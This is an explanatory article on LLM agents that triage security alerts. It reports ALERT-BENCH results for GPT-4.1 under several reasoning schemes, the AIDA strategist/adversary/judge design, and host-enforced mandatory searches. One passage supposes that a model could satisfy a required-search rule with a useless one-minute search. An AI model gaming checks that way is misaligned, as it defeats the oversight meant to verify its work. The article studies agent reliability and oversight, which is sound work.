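ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tests how well agents plan when they can't write their own queries. It replays four days of logs from a simulated company network through a SIEM. The agent starts with one alert and decides what else to look up. Its tools let it fetch alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or username, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and identify the machine behind an alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 came from an attack.

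The researchers gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, these tools and organised its work in five ways:

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 51.6% |
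| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its decision, then revises it | 70.2% |

The rates for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from other figures in the paper.

The simplest approach missed the fewest attack alerts. Asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and turning 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 mistakes and made 132 correct decisions wrong. In most of Self-Refine's changes, the model had found no new records and had just reinterpreted what it already had.

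Agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

Empty searches gave the agents almost no useful information about whether an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, the agents dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts after finding no records, so they were right about 82% of the time. Dismissing alerts at random would have worked equally well, because 82% of all the alerts in the test were harmless.

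The empty searches may not have caused all of those mistakes, because some attacks may have left fewer traces to find. Empty searches also occurred in only about a third of the 602 wrong dismissals. In the other 391, the agent found some records and still reached the wrong verdict.

The agents probably had enough information to escalate most of the attack alerts. At least one of the five approaches escalated the alert in 199 of the 225 cases (88.4%), and all five used the same model and queries. Some of those verdicts may have been lucky, or based on the alert's own text. Escalating every alert that any of the approaches flagged would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts.

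### What counts as a missed attack

The dismissal rates are per alert, not per attack. All 225 attack alerts came from one simulated campaign, and even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them. An analyst who received those 67 might well have discovered the campaign.

Almost all of the attack alerts also came from scanning, in which the attacker looks for hidden web pages, open services or weaknesses in the website's software. Only two came from a later stage, when the attacker gained wider control of a machine. Kersten and colleagues note that analysts can often dismiss a port scan if the target never replied. Some of the "missed attacks" in ALERT-BENCH might therefore be alerts that a real SOC would choose to ignore.

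The sample was also unusually easy to sort with a fixed rule. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A playbook with the single instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms.

An engineer would have needed to know the answers to write that instruction with confidence. On a busy public website, broken links and faulty programs would probably trigger the same rules. Even so, the agents could count and compare alerts by rule, but they didn't make good use of the pattern.

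### How AIDA reorganises the investigation

The researchers used these results to design AIDA, which has the same queries but divides the work among three model roles and an ordinary program:

1. The Strategist decides what to look up, with up to five searches in a round. It then proposes a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
2. The Executor, the ordinary program, runs the searches. It records each result in a shared ledger and distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
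3. The Adversary reads the proposed verdict and the evidence, without the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
4. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or asks for another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds.

The Judge needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It should dismiss one only if the evidence gives a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing the alert.

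In one case, the Strategist proposed that seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes were an attack. The Adversary replied that all of them came from one internal address, with no failed attempts, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA dismissed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It averaged 4.79 tool calls before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. The other approaches each made about as many calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

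AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. Of the 230 alerts it escalated, 218 came from the attack. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, most escalated alerts would probably be false alarms. At AIDA's false-alarm rate, 10,000 harmless alerts would produce about 117 false alarms, still far fewer alerts than an analyst would otherwise have to read. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest approach cost less than 2 cents.

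The seven mistakes included all three alerts from scans for open services and one of the two alerts from the attacker gaining wider control. These numbers are too small to support a general conclusion, but a SOC would care more about the alert from the attacker gaining control than about another web scan.

AIDA's instructions may have suited this test well. The researchers refined them on 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack, and the instructions include a warning that an alert's own text may be the only sign of a scan. With no changes, AIDA also did well on a second simulated attack, escalating 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms. But both sets of logs come from the same collection, so its performance in a real company is still uncertain.

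### Stronger evidence before dismissal and separate review

The researchers removed parts of AIDA and tested each version on 300 alerts. The counts below follow from the rates they report:

| Version | Attack alerts caught, out of 54 | False alarms, out of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
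| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attack alerts as the full system, so separate review can't explain why AIDA missed so few. The better explanation is probably the Strategist's instructions, which describe a wrong dismissal as much worse than an unnecessary escalation. They also tell the model to try other search terms and time windows when a search finds nothing, and not to treat missing evidence as a sign that an alert is harmless. The Executor's ledger may have helped too, since every version had it.

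Changing a few instructions takes little work, and a SOC could add them to almost any agent, but a model has to apply them. The host can check that at least one search returned records, but it can't easily check whether the records justify a dismissal. An attacker might also plant a harmless explanation in the logs, so it would be safer to accept such explanations only from records that outsiders can't edit. The researchers suggest giving AIDA access to maintenance and change records, though their reason is that some events are ambiguous without them.

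Separate review mainly reduced false alarms. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, but all 31 cases were harmless alerts that the Strategist would have escalated. The Judge never reversed a decision to dismiss a real attack. Fewer false alarms still help analysts, and separate review did much better than self-review, but the full system used more than five times as many tokens as the Strategist alone.

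The Adversary and the Judge can't run searches, so they depend on what the Strategist found. In the second simulated attack, the Strategist investigated one request from a scan by searching for the exact web address. The attacker had requested that address only once, so the search returned just the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted the dismissal of the alert. The Judge could have asked for another round, but never did in the main test with GPT-4.1.

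A reviewer that could run a few searches might have looked up everything the attacker's machine had requested and found the rest of the scan. It would need only the same reviewed queries, so this would not widen its access.

The value of further rounds also depends on the model. With GPT-OSS 120B, they corrected seven wrong verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 but made 33 correct ones wrong, and the full system caught only five of the 54 attack alerts. AIDA did as well with another small model, Qwen3.5 9B, as with GPT-4.1.

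### Mandatory searches

AIDA fixes the stages of an investigation but lets the model choose the searches, and the model's instructions state that there is "no fixed investigation playbook". An alternative is to require certain searches for each kind of alert. For an unusual login, these might cover failed logins for the account, failed logins from the address, and what the account did afterwards. The search for failed logins from the address would have revealed the attack on Larsen's account.

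The evidence for mandatory searches is indirect. Kersten and colleagues devised checks that helped people, and fixed steps probably helped the agents that Mao and colleagues tested. Nobody appears to have tested a list of mandatory searches on ALERT-BENCH.

The list's effect depends on how the SOC enforces it. Banstola and colleagues put their SOC's procedures in the instructions of an agent that drafts reports for analysts. The agent finished seven of eight real tickets faster than the researchers did by hand, and an analyst reviews each report. But a model can skip a step that exists only in its instructions, and a busy analyst may not notice the omission.

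The host can enforce the list more reliably, because it already records every call. It could reject a verdict of "harmless" until every required search has run. It should also fill in the values from the alert, since a model could otherwise satisfy the rule with a useless search that covers one minute. A search that timed out shouldn't count. It is simplest for the host to run the required searches itself and give the model the results at the start, so the model can't omit any of them.

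The agent can still run other permitted queries and escalate an alert at any time, but it can't dismiss one early. Kersten and colleagues warn that playbooks which reduce analysts to carrying out an algorithm may contribute to burnout. This concern doesn't apply to software, which can repeat the same searches on thousands of alerts.

Required searches don't ensure that the model interprets the results correctly, and most of the wrong dismissals on ALERT-BENCH came after the agent had found some records. Engineers also have to keep the lists up to date, as they do with query templates. If no list covers an alert's type, the host could send the alert to an analyst by default. A SOC that sees many new kinds of alert would then save less work, at least until its engineers had written more lists.
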